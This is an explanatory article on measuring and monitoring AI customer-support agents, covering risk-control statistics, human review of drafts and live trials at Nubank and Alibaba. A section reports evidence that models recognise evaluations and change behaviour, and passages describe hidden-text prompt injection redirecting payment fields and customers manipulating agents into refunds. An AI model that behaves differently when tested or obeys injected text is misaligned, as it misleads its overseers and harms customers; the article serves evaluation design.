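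*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives the same kind of guarantee and shows how to avoid the correction. The company orders its thresholds before it looks at the labels, usually from strictest to loosest. It then tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. This works because the company can accept a threshold that is too risky only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time.

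Suppose the lamp shop fixed its bands in advance and wants a selective risk below 6%:

| Replies sent | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band A | 3 of 300 | 1.0% | 2.6% | Pass |
| Bands A and B | 13 of 500 | 2.6% | 4.1% | Pass |
| Bands A to C | 37 of 700 | 5.3% | 6.9% | Fail, so stop |

The shop may send bands A and B. It would also have sent band C if it had relied on the observed rates alone. The method works poorly for very low limits, because the strictest threshold, which is tested first, has the fewest tickets above it. If the limit is 1% and only 100 replies pass that first threshold, the test fails there, even if all 100 are right.

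Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add one imaginary error to the labelled data and choose the least strict threshold that still meets the limit:

(errors + 1) / (tickets + 1) ≤ limit

The guarantee covers the average over many companies that follow the rule, so any one of them may exceed the limit. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10%, the average error over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the error must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

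The method also needs an error measure that never rises when the threshold is raised. Selective risk can rise. For example, if the agent sends 100 replies, two of which are wrong, and a higher threshold holds back ten of the right ones, selective risk goes from 2% to 2.2%. The method can instead use the share of all tickets that receive a wrong reply without review. For bands A and B this is (13 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or 1.4%. A company that quotes this figure should add that only half the tickets get a reply without review, so 1.4% of all tickets is equivalent to about 2.8% of the replies sent.

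Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk by adding a margin to the limit:

margin = 2 × max(limit, 1 − limit) × K / (tickets + 1)

K is the average, over samples, of the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one ticket is left out. With a K of five, a 5% limit and 1,000 tickets, the margin is about 0.95 percentage points. K should be small when the score ranks replies well. The proof assumes that no two replies have the same score, but language models that state their own confidence often give different replies the same score.

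Researchers have begun to use these methods on agents and judges. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone, to limit how often it carries out harmful actions. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies it to an agent's whole run, because a final answer can look fine even after a bad lookup.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set two confidence thresholds for a judge model in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*. The judge answers from memory if it is confident enough, searches the web if it isn't, and abstains if it is still unsure after searching. Their basic version picks the best pair of thresholds without correcting for the number of pairs tried, although they prove their guarantee for a pair fixed in advance. They also report a version with a Bonferroni correction. With 500 candidates for each threshold, there are 250,000 pairs, and this correction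 would raise the number of error-free cases needed from 299 to 1,535. A help desk that sets separate thresholds for sending and drafting should therefore try only a few values of each.

None of these methods can make a weak agent safe and useful at the same time. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must hold back:

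(error rate on all cases − limit) / (1 − limit)

The lamp shop's agent gets 15.2% of all tickets wrong, so even with a score that ranks every wrong reply below every right one, the shop would have to hold back at least 14% of tickets to meet a 1% limit. With its real score, it had to hold back 70% just to reach an observed error rate of 1%. Kotte tested modest-sized open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. At strict limits, the three methods found an acceptable threshold in only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit.

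### Rare and costly failures

A low average error rate gives little information about a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tickets. If the agent gives a thief control of a customer's account once in 10,000 replies, at an average cost of $20,000, that adds $2 to the expected cost of each reply, five times the $0.40 from band A's ordinary mistakes. A sample of 300 tickets has only a 3% chance of including such a case. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 error-free tickets above the threshold.

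An average can also hide problems with one kind of request, as it did with the lamp shop's damage claims. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found an extreme case in tests that used text hidden in emails and documents, meant to change what an agent did. They looked at each field in the agent's tool calls, such as the body of an email or the account that receives a payment. On one benchmark, a limit of 10% on all fields together produced an overall failure rate of only 2.9%, but every attacked field that determined where something went got through.

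They address this by setting a separate threshold and limit for each kind of field. The extra imaginary error then becomes important, because even with no failures among n examples, conformal risk control can't certify a failure rate below 1 / (n + 1). With 20 damage claims, the lowest rate it can certify is 4.8%. Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 examples of fields containing passwords or other credentials, far too few for a 1% limit, so they pooled the rarest high-risk fields. Pooling increases the sample size but brings back some of the averaging that separate limits were meant to remove.

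For the rarest failures, a company has to choose the test cases itself. It can collect past tickets that led to chargebacks, legal complaints or account thefts, and write others to cover gaps. For the lamp shop, these might include a request to change the account's email address just before a refund, a claim for a lamp that the customer already returned, and a refund call that fails halfway. An agent can respond differently each time, so each case needs several runs. An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of 20 has only a 40% chance of making it at least once in ten runs.

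The company should report results on chosen tickets separately from results on the random sample. Suppose the agent gets 5 of 500 random tickets wrong and 20 of 100 chosen ones. The combined error rate of 4.2% doesn't describe any real group of customers. Weighting can correct the rate when a random sample includes extra damage claims, but it can't here because nobody knows how often the chosen cases occur or how typical they are. A useful report would be "1% wrong on random tickets, and 20 failures in 100 chosen cases, 12 of them refunds above the limit".

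The same caution applies to published tests. Atreya and colleagues report that the NatWest agent's guardrails were 96–98% accurate on synthetic scenarios. Those figures help find weak spots, but they don't estimate how many bank customers will encounter a guardrail failure.

A single failure in a chosen case is often a good enough reason to take the action away from the agent, whatever the average.

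### When new tickets stop resembling the old ones

All these calculations assume that future tickets will be like those in the replay. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method and *Learn then Test* treat old and new tickets as independent draws from one unchanging source. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new tickets is equally likely. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) points out that exchangeability may not hold in practice. At a help desk, it will eventually fail.

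| Change | What to check | When to run the replay again |
|---|---|---|
| New product | Share of tickets about products that weren't in the replay | When the first few hundred tickets about it are closed |
| Seasonal peak | Mix of request types, compared with the replay | Before each peak, using last year's tickets; also if a risky category doubles its share |
| Policy change | Old tickets that now have a different right answer | Before the new policy takes effect |
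| New model version | Both versions on the same tickets, including how many replies pass the threshold | Before any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |
| Customers adapt to the AI | Length and content of first messages; attempts to give the agent instructions | After the first month live, and after any successful manipulation |

The triggers in the last column are sensible starting points, and each company will have to adjust them to its own volume and risks.

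**New products.** A shop that starts selling smart lamps has no old tickets about them, and the agent may answer confidently from the help article for ordinary lamps. The shop should hold those replies as drafts until it has labelled enough tickets about smart lamps. The required sample size is the same as before, so 50 good replies are not enough to show an error rate below 5%.

**Seasonal peaks.** A change in the mix of tickets can raise the error rate even if the agent handles each kind as well as before. Damage claims were only 10% of the replies in bands A and B but accounted for most of the errors. If careless Christmas packing raises their share to 30%, selective risk goes from 2.6% to 6.0%. The shop can calculate this from the results it already has, but it needs a new replay if the questions within a category change, for example when customers start asking whether a lamp will arrive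 by Christmas Eve.

**Policy changes.** These are the easiest to see coming, but automatic monitoring can miss them. Opoku and Banahene suggest weighting the old runs by how closely they resemble a current one, then calculating an effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If only 50 of 1,000 replayed tickets resemble today's and the rest get almost no weight, n_eff is about 50. Even with no errors among those 50, the upper limit on the error rate would be 5.8%. A drop in n_eff is a good way to notice new products or unusual complaints. But if the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, customers will write much the same messages as before, so n_eff will stay high even though the right answers have changed. The company therefore has to make policy changes trigger a retest, so that nobody can publish a new return period without rerunning the tickets about returns.

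**New model versions.** The company should run the old and new versions on the same tickets and look at the replies that changed. If the new version corrects 20 old mistakes and makes 15 new ones, the overall error rate falls, but the 15 new mistakes may all be refunds to the wrong account. The old threshold may also not suit the new scores. If the threshold is 0.95, and 60% of replies now score above it instead of 30%, the agent will send twice as many replies unless the company changes the threshold. Where the vendor can update a model without notice, the company can run a fixed set of perhaps 50 old tickets every day and look for sudden changes in the replies or scores.

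**Customers who know an AI answers.** People may write "refund lamp" to an AI when they would have written three polite sentences to a person, or repeat "agent" until someone takes over. The company can check for this by comparing first messages from before and after the launch. Manipulation is more serious because the customer is looking for a ticket that the AI will get wrong. If someone finds a sentence that gets a refund without proof and posts it online, 100 of the next 1,000 tickets could include it. An error rate measured on honest past tickets can't put a limit on the errors this would cause. The company should add new tricks to the chosen cases and pause the affected action while it tests a fix.

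Rahman and colleagues found that their separate limits held in all eight changed conditions in one comparison. They still call a result a certificate only when the new data resemble the old or after they have recalibrated.

A fixed threshold can fail badly after a large change in the data. Kotte applied thresholds from one dataset to another, in cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit before any filtering. After filtering, the error rate was still above the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each labelled result didn't solve this, but it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor that was given the right answer for every case correctly approved none of the 16 transfers.

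A help desk can keep labelling a random sample of the replies it sends, since it never gets the right answer for every case. Suppose people check 50 replies a week and investigate if they find two or more errors. If the true error rate rises from 1% to 5%, they will have a 72% chance of detecting the rise in any given week. If the rate stays at 1%, about 9% of weeks will produce a false alarm, or four or five a year. That many false alarms is acceptable because the check detects most large changes within a fortnight, but it will be slow to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

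### Whether the agent notices the test

An agent might also behave differently because it suspects that a replay is a test. The evidence for this comes from alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception or disobedience, not from replays of support tickets. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in pre-release tests. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

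Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of one set of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction.

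A support agent has less obvious reason to act differently in a test when the question is about a lamp, but a replay still contains clues that it is a test, such as refunds that always succeed and customer names that have all been replaced. A company can remove the clues it knows about, then compare the replay with a live shadow run on similar tickets. If the agent refuses doubtful refunds in the replay but grants them in the shadow run, the company should trust the shadow run until it finds out why the results differ.

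## What reviewed drafts and live trials have shown

When an AI agent writes drafts, a support worker reads each one while the ticket is still open, with the current policy and the customer's real account on screen. The workers' verdicts therefore reflect new products and rules that a replay of past tickets can't cover.

Langfuse considers the edits workers make to a draft before sending it the most reliable kind of user signal. In its example, workers suddenly start correcting drafts about troubleshooting. In the records, the agent keeps describing an export window that has since changed, because its index of help articles is out of date. The team refreshes the index and the corrections fall. Langfuse considers the agent ready for customers when its drafts go out mostly unchanged in every category. This test relies on workers correcting the drafts that are wrong.

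### What workers do with a draft

| What the worker does | Obvious meaning | Other possible meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the draft unchanged | It is right | The worker didn't read it, or missed the error |
| Makes a small edit | It is nearly right | The edit corrects a $400 refund to $40, or fixes a comma and leaves the $400 |
| Rewrites most of it | It is wrong | The worker dislikes the tone or the length |
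| Discards it | It is wrong | The ticket needed no reply, or this worker never uses drafts |

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Alibaba ran in January and February 2024 with 5,940 support workers who had less than a year in the job. About half of them, chosen at random, got an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start of each chat. They could send a draft with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

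On average, an Alibaba worker sent unchanged drafts in 21.9% of a day's chats and edited drafts in 7.0%. Langfuse's "mostly unchanged" is therefore true if Alibaba counts only the drafts its workers used, 76% of which needed no changes, but not if it counts all chats.

The unchanged share also rose steadily over the four weeks, while the edited share stayed about level. Ni and colleagues think this was because the workers were getting used to the tool, though by Langfuse's test it looks like the AI agent was improving. Access to the drafts did not significantly change how often customers came back within three days about the same issue.

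Workers varied widely in how often they accepted drafts. Of those with the assistant, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Newer workers and those with lower customer ratings used it more, and workers used it less when they had more chats open. A change in the rota can therefore change the acceptance rate. It is safer to compare each worker's acceptance rate with their own past rate, and to leave out workers who accept everything or nothing.

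Most other research on drafts comes from hospitals, where language models draft replies to patients' messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff at one New York health system used 19.4% of drafts. But the software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no response, so many of the unused drafts may have been fine.

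Whether staff use or discard a draft gives some indication of its quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automatic checker to count errors in 1,570 drafts. The checker counted 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded. By this count, staff still used some drafts with errors. A few subtle errors, such as failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts, and could easily be chance.

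The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance, since a doctor who cuts an AI draft in half may be removing a dangerous mistake or just a few polite sentences. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025) cites a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which doctors kept the pleasantries from AI drafts but changed the substance. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, in which AI drafts often ran too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details.

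Each time a worker changes or discards a draft, the help desk can ask for the reason: wrong fact, wrong policy, wrong action, something missing, or style. This takes only one extra click per edit and lets the company count corrections such as $400 to $40 separately from style changes such as "Hi" to "Dear". It doesn't help with drafts that nobody changed.

### How often people miss errors

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025). They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the drafts with errors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Afterwards, 90% called the drafts trustworthy.

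According to the medical reference service epocrates, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in about 67% of those drafts, they must have edited roughly a quarter of the erroneous drafts and still left the error in. A company that treats every edited draft as corrected would count those errors as caught.

This was a simulation with 20 people, and results from doctors answering patients may not carry over to support workers answering customers. But the two-thirds miss rate is above the rate of about 58% at which drafting stopped being worthwhile for the lamp shop. The miss rate could be even higher when errors are rare. More than one in five of Biro's drafts was wrong, while a good agent might produce one bad draft in 50. Patrick Hall of George Washington University warns in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (2026) that people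 who check a system every day and never find anything wrong will stop paying attention.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but they often still are. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers got 79.7% of mammograms right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The wrong suggestions misled readers who had the skill to get the answer right.

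Human review worked much better in a study cited by *For the record* (2026), a survey of speech-recognition tools for medical notes, where it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One possible reason is that speech recognition tends to produce garbled words that stand out, while a wrong refund date from a language model looks just like a right one.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal drafting, points out that nothing in a text indicates what is missing from it, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. Suppose the lamp's owner mentions that the crack has exposed a wire. The draft correctly promises a refund but doesn't warn the owner to unplug the lamp. A worker who checks the draft sentence by sentence will approve it, because every sentence is true.

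Accountability also affects how carefully people review AI output. In *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees, put participants in scenarios such as handling a refund request with an AI-written report. People who didn't expect to have to justify their checking were more likely to accept output with errors, especially when the task was complicated and the workload heavy, as at a busy help desk. The scenarios were imaginary, so the results show what makes checking worse but not how many errors real support workers miss.

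Kunz and Le recommend making one named person responsible for checking each AI output, and holding people accountable for results more than for following steps. A target of 200 reviewed drafts a day does the opposite, because a worker can meet it without reading the drafts.

A company can measure how often its workers miss errors by planting some in the drafts they review. It can change the amount, date or policy in some drafts and remove a necessary warning from others. If a worker approves one of these drafts, the software stops it from reaching the customer. If workers approve 40 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably between 30% and 50%. The planted errors need to be as subtle as the agent's own, so the best source is the mistakes it made in the replay.

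### Comparing answers without showing the draft

Hiding drafts is another way to stop them from influencing people. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth, 2025) proposes a test for companies that sell a product as AI when people do most of the work behind it. The coefficient α is the share of decisions the AI makes alone, and the paper suggests a target of about 0.8 before launch.

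The test has two stages. The first measures α, the share of test cases where the AI's confidence is above a threshold, whether or not the AI is right. The GPT-4o-mini ticket classifier that reported a confidence of 1.000 on every IT ticket would get a perfect α of 1 on those tickets, although it was wrong on more than half of them.

The second stage is a live shadow run, and it is much better. A person decides each case without seeing the AI's decision, and the software compares the two. It labels every disagreement "Human-Required":

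α = (all cases − cases with a disagreement) / all cases

Mairittha and colleagues report one case study, in which the first version of the system scored 0.45 and failed. After three rounds of re-engineering, the system scored 0.85 and passed.

Keeping the person blind to the AI's decision is an excellent idea, and any company running a shadow test should copy it. The flaw is in treating every disagreement as a failure of the AI. Suppose an agent and a support worker each handle the same 1,000 tickets, and a third person who knows the policy well judges the results:

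| Result | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Same decision, and it is right | 820 |
| Same decision, and it is wrong | 30 |
| Different decisions, only the agent is right | 60 |
| Different decisions, only the worker is right | 50 |
| Different decisions, both acceptable (a refund or a replacement) | 40 |

Here α is 0.85, but the agent is right on 920 tickets and the worker on 910. The worker did better than the agent on only 50 of the 150 "Human-Required" tickets, and the 30 tickets that both got wrong count as successes. A team that keeps re-engineering the agent to raise α will also teach it to repeat the workers' mistakes.

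The company can fix this by having the third person judge all 150 disagreements and a random sample of the 850 agreements. For free-text replies, it also has to compare the decision (refund, amount, deadline) instead of the wording, since two correct replies almost never match word for word.

### Errors in replies that nobody reviews

Once the agent sends its most confident replies directly, workers see only the rest. Suppose a help desk gets 10,000 tickets a week. The agent sends 5,000 replies directly, drafts 3,000 for workers to review and hands over the other 2,000 tickets. Workers correct 360 of the drafts, or 12%. Of the replies sent directly, 100 are also wrong, but nobody knows it.

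Then a courier changes its delivery times. The agent keeps quoting the old ones with high confidence, and the number of wrong replies rises from 100 a week to 400. None of them appear in the draft queue, where the correction rate stays at 12%. If the company recalibrates its confidence scores with that week's corrections, it will have no examples of the high-confidence replies where the errors increased.

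This is a missing-label problem because the confidence score determines which replies get a label, so the labels can't show where the score itself is wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar situation in the US food-assistance programme, where AI flags payments that may contain errors. When people reviewed only what the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target if the AI caught 60% of detectable errors, and 21 if it caught all of them. When people also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, the numbers were 25 and 27. Ordinary review combined with the 60% detector therefore did better than the perfect detector alone. The simulation depends on assumed rates, but this result makes sense because some errors never produce a flag.

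The remedy is to audit a random sample of the replies the agent sends directly. If the company checks 200 of the 5,000 each week and finds four wrong, the best estimate is that 2% are wrong, or 100 a week, but the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 5%. Four weeks at the same rate would give 16 errors in 800 replies and narrow the range to roughly 1% to 3%.

Each audited reply represents 25 that the agent sent, so the company has to give it 25 times the weight of a reviewed draft. The raw labels show 364 errors in 3,200 replies, or 11.4%. With the weights, the estimate for everything the agent wrote is

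(360 + 4 × 25) / 8,000 = 5.75%

The company should use the same weights whenever it recalibrates. It can audit some kinds of reply more heavily, such as those about refunds, as long as every reply has some chance of selection and it adjusts the weights to match.

Biro's doctors and Dratsch's radiologists show why auditors should work out the answer before they read the agent's reply. If an audit takes as long as answering a ticket, which costs $4, then 200 audits a week cost $800, compared with $20,000 for handing all 5,000 tickets to workers. The audit won't protect many customers directly, since it finds only about one in 25 of the wrong replies. The cost formula in Mairittha and colleagues' paper has a term for reviewing some of the decisions the AI makes alone, but they don't work out how often to do it.

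The company can also send a small random share of the tickets the agent is confident about to support workers instead. At 2%, that is 100 tickets a week. These tickets form a permanent comparison group, so if more customers start coming back after the agent's replies, the company can check whether the same is happening after the workers' replies. Because the group is small, it takes a full year to measure the workers' rate to within about one percentage point, assuming about 20% of customers normally come back.

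### Nubank's trials

Few public studies in customer support have examined how offline test results relate to results with real customers. Gupta and colleagues ran the most detailed one, on the Nubank agent that answers "where is my card?"

They first built five judges, each answering one yes-or-no question about a conversation. Three operations analysts labelled between 90 and 888 examples for each judge and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, the majority label was used. A method called GEPA then improved the judges' instructions. It used a stronger model to study each judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons and propose new instructions, and kept those that worked better. All five judges ran on GPT-4.1-mini throughout. The results below are for examples that GEPA hadn't used.

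| What the judge checks | Always giving the commoner answer | First instructions | Optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of the customer's input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Use of card-delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

With its first instructions, the judge that checks customer input was worse than no judge. Optimisation helped every time, but the judge for delivery data was still wrong about a quarter of the time, and delivery data is central to this agent's work.

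The published margins of error, at most 0.8 points for the optimised judges, cover only how much the result varied when the researchers reran the same test. The input judge had 90 examples, 30% of them for testing, so its 88.9% accuracy is 24 right out of 27. With so few test examples, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 98%.

Optimisation also made different models agree more. On card reissues, agreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from a kappa of 0 to 0.745. Gupta and colleagues attribute the 0 to the smaller model giving every conversation the same verdict. That is hard to reconcile with its 77.8% accuracy in the table, since always giving the more common answer would have been right only 51% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right, because models with the same instructions can make the same mistakes.

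The company then ran 11 versions of the agent, V0 to V10, with real customers. Each new version started at 1% of traffic and moved to larger shares, and the team used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions. V0 could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also follow a step-by-step routine, track deliveries, detect frustrated customers, and order a replacement card without human help.

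By the end, tNPS had risen by 37 points and the self-service rate by 29 percentage points. V8 and V10 had the largest drops in offline failure rate, roughly 20 to 25 points, and the largest gains in tNPS. V6 barely improved either offline or with customers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline scores reliably predict live results.

Offline scores did predict live results here, but the evidence is limited to eleven data points. If the measured correlation were 0.8, for example, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.95. The versions also differ a lot. An agent that can replace a lost card will please both judges and customers more than one that can't, and almost any sensible test would detect the difference. Most companies want to use offline scores for the harder job of choosing between two versions that differ by a few sentences of instructions.

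The screening also leaves some labels missing. Versions that the judges rejected early didn't get a full trial, so nobody knows how many of them customers would have liked. Trials of the surviving versions can still show that a good score tends to go with a good result.

Some of the rise in tNPS may come from handing over difficult customers, since at least one version began to hand over frustrated customers sooner. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the self-service rate rose at the same time. It is a better explanation for gains where self-service hardly moved. The results for all five of the bank's agents are:

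| Agent | Change in tNPS | Change in self-service rate | tNPS compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

(Gupta and colleagues blame the one fall in self-service on temporary failures in requests to the language model.)

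All five agents improved on tNPS, which is good evidence that the general method works at this bank. But the size of the offline improvement is a poor guide to the size of the live one. The debt agent's failure rate fell by only 3.5 points while its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures on account-specific context fell by about 15 points and its failures on empathy by 11, yet its tNPS rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own judges and starting point, so a company can't use the relationship it found for card delivery to forecast the results for debt.

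The last column makes the AI agents look better than they are if the human experts mostly get the customers whom the AI couldn't help. Those customers have harder problems and have already had one failed conversation. A fair comparison would randomly assign the same kinds of ticket to the AI agents and the human experts.

Nubank has more than 100 million customers, so few companies could run these trials the same way. A help desk with 10,000 tickets a week would send only 100 of them to the new version at 1% of traffic. If 17% of customers answer the survey, the same share that left ratings at Alibaba, the help desk would get 17 scores a week. A rise of 37 points would show up within about two or three weeks. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise of five points, the help desk would need roughly 2,000 scores, which would take more than two years to collect. It would have to give the new version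 a much larger share of traffic or accept that it could detect only large differences.

### Alibaba's trial and late handovers

Wang and colleagues ran a trial on Taobao from 15 to 31 August 2024, using an agent that Alibaba had built that May. The technology is now dated, but the trial remains valuable because it used random assignment and recorded what happened after each handover. Of the 647 support workers, 302 supervised the agent and 345 worked without it. The trial covered 680,676 chats, but only 5.8% of them were simple enough for the agent to take.

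On those chats, ratings fell by 0.412 points. Repeat contact rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the estimate was 2.5 points and statistically significant, so the agent may well have left slightly more problems unsolved.

They then compared the agent's chats with similar chats handled entirely by workers in the other group, according to how each of the agent's chats ended:

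| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | −0.858 |
| Software found the problem was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

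(Wang and colleagues give lengths on a logarithmic scale and read them directly as percentages, so their figure for the first row is 64.6% shorter. The table converts them.)

Handovers involving frustrated customers had the worst ratings per chat but were rare. If customers in each group were about equally likely to leave a rating, roughly two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats the agent finished alone.

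A replay that scored only whether the agent solved the problem would not have shown that customers liked it much less. Customers came back about as often after chats the agent finished alone as after talking to a person, and the agent's chats took half the time. In Alibaba's earlier trial of drafts, repeat contact also didn't change significantly, but ratings rose slightly, by 0.042 points. A test based on resolution alone would not have distinguished the two systems.

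Such a replay would also miss effects on other customers. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose by 0.091 points. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so average ratings across the trial didn't change significantly.

The figures for frustrated customers need more caution than the overall result, because Wang and colleagues matched these chats instead of assigning them at random. They matched on factors such as the topic, the tone of the first message and the worker's past ratings. But the agent's chats are in the last row because the customer became frustrated later, while many of the matched customers started out the same way and stayed calm. Some of the 0.928-point gap would therefore exist even if the agent had done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the first row is stronger evidence against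 the agent, because those chats went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, and their ratings were still 0.858 points lower.

It makes sense that a late handover often fails to rescue the conversation. The software tended to detect frustration late in the chat, after several useless exchanges. By then the customer had lost time and patience, which the worker couldn't restore by fixing the order. Handovers for technical reasons came much earlier, while customers were still fairly calm, and these customers' ratings were no worse than usual.

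Workers also did less after the late handovers. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical handover, and were less likely to take the initiative in explaining or following up, though they were just as empathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up when a chat looks beyond saving. Part of the difference may be that a chat near its end needs fewer messages, but that wouldn't explain the six-point rise in repeat contact, which suggests that some of these customers still had their original problem.

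Giving support workers AI-drafted replies may not help much after a late handover. Wang and colleagues cite a year-long experiment by Zhang and Narayandas as evidence that AI assistance does poorly when the company has already let the customer down. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes the experiment, in which AI suggested replies to 138 support workers across more than 250,000 conversations.

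The most promising change is to hand chats over to workers sooner. When workers stepped in early on their own initiative, their chats had, if anything, fewer repeat contacts than the matched ones, though they may have picked chats they could save. A company can test this by setting the frustration alarm to go off after the first sign of annoyance for a random half of customers and at the usual point for the rest. It can then compare repeat contacts and ratings for everyone in each half, including customers who never triggered the alarm.
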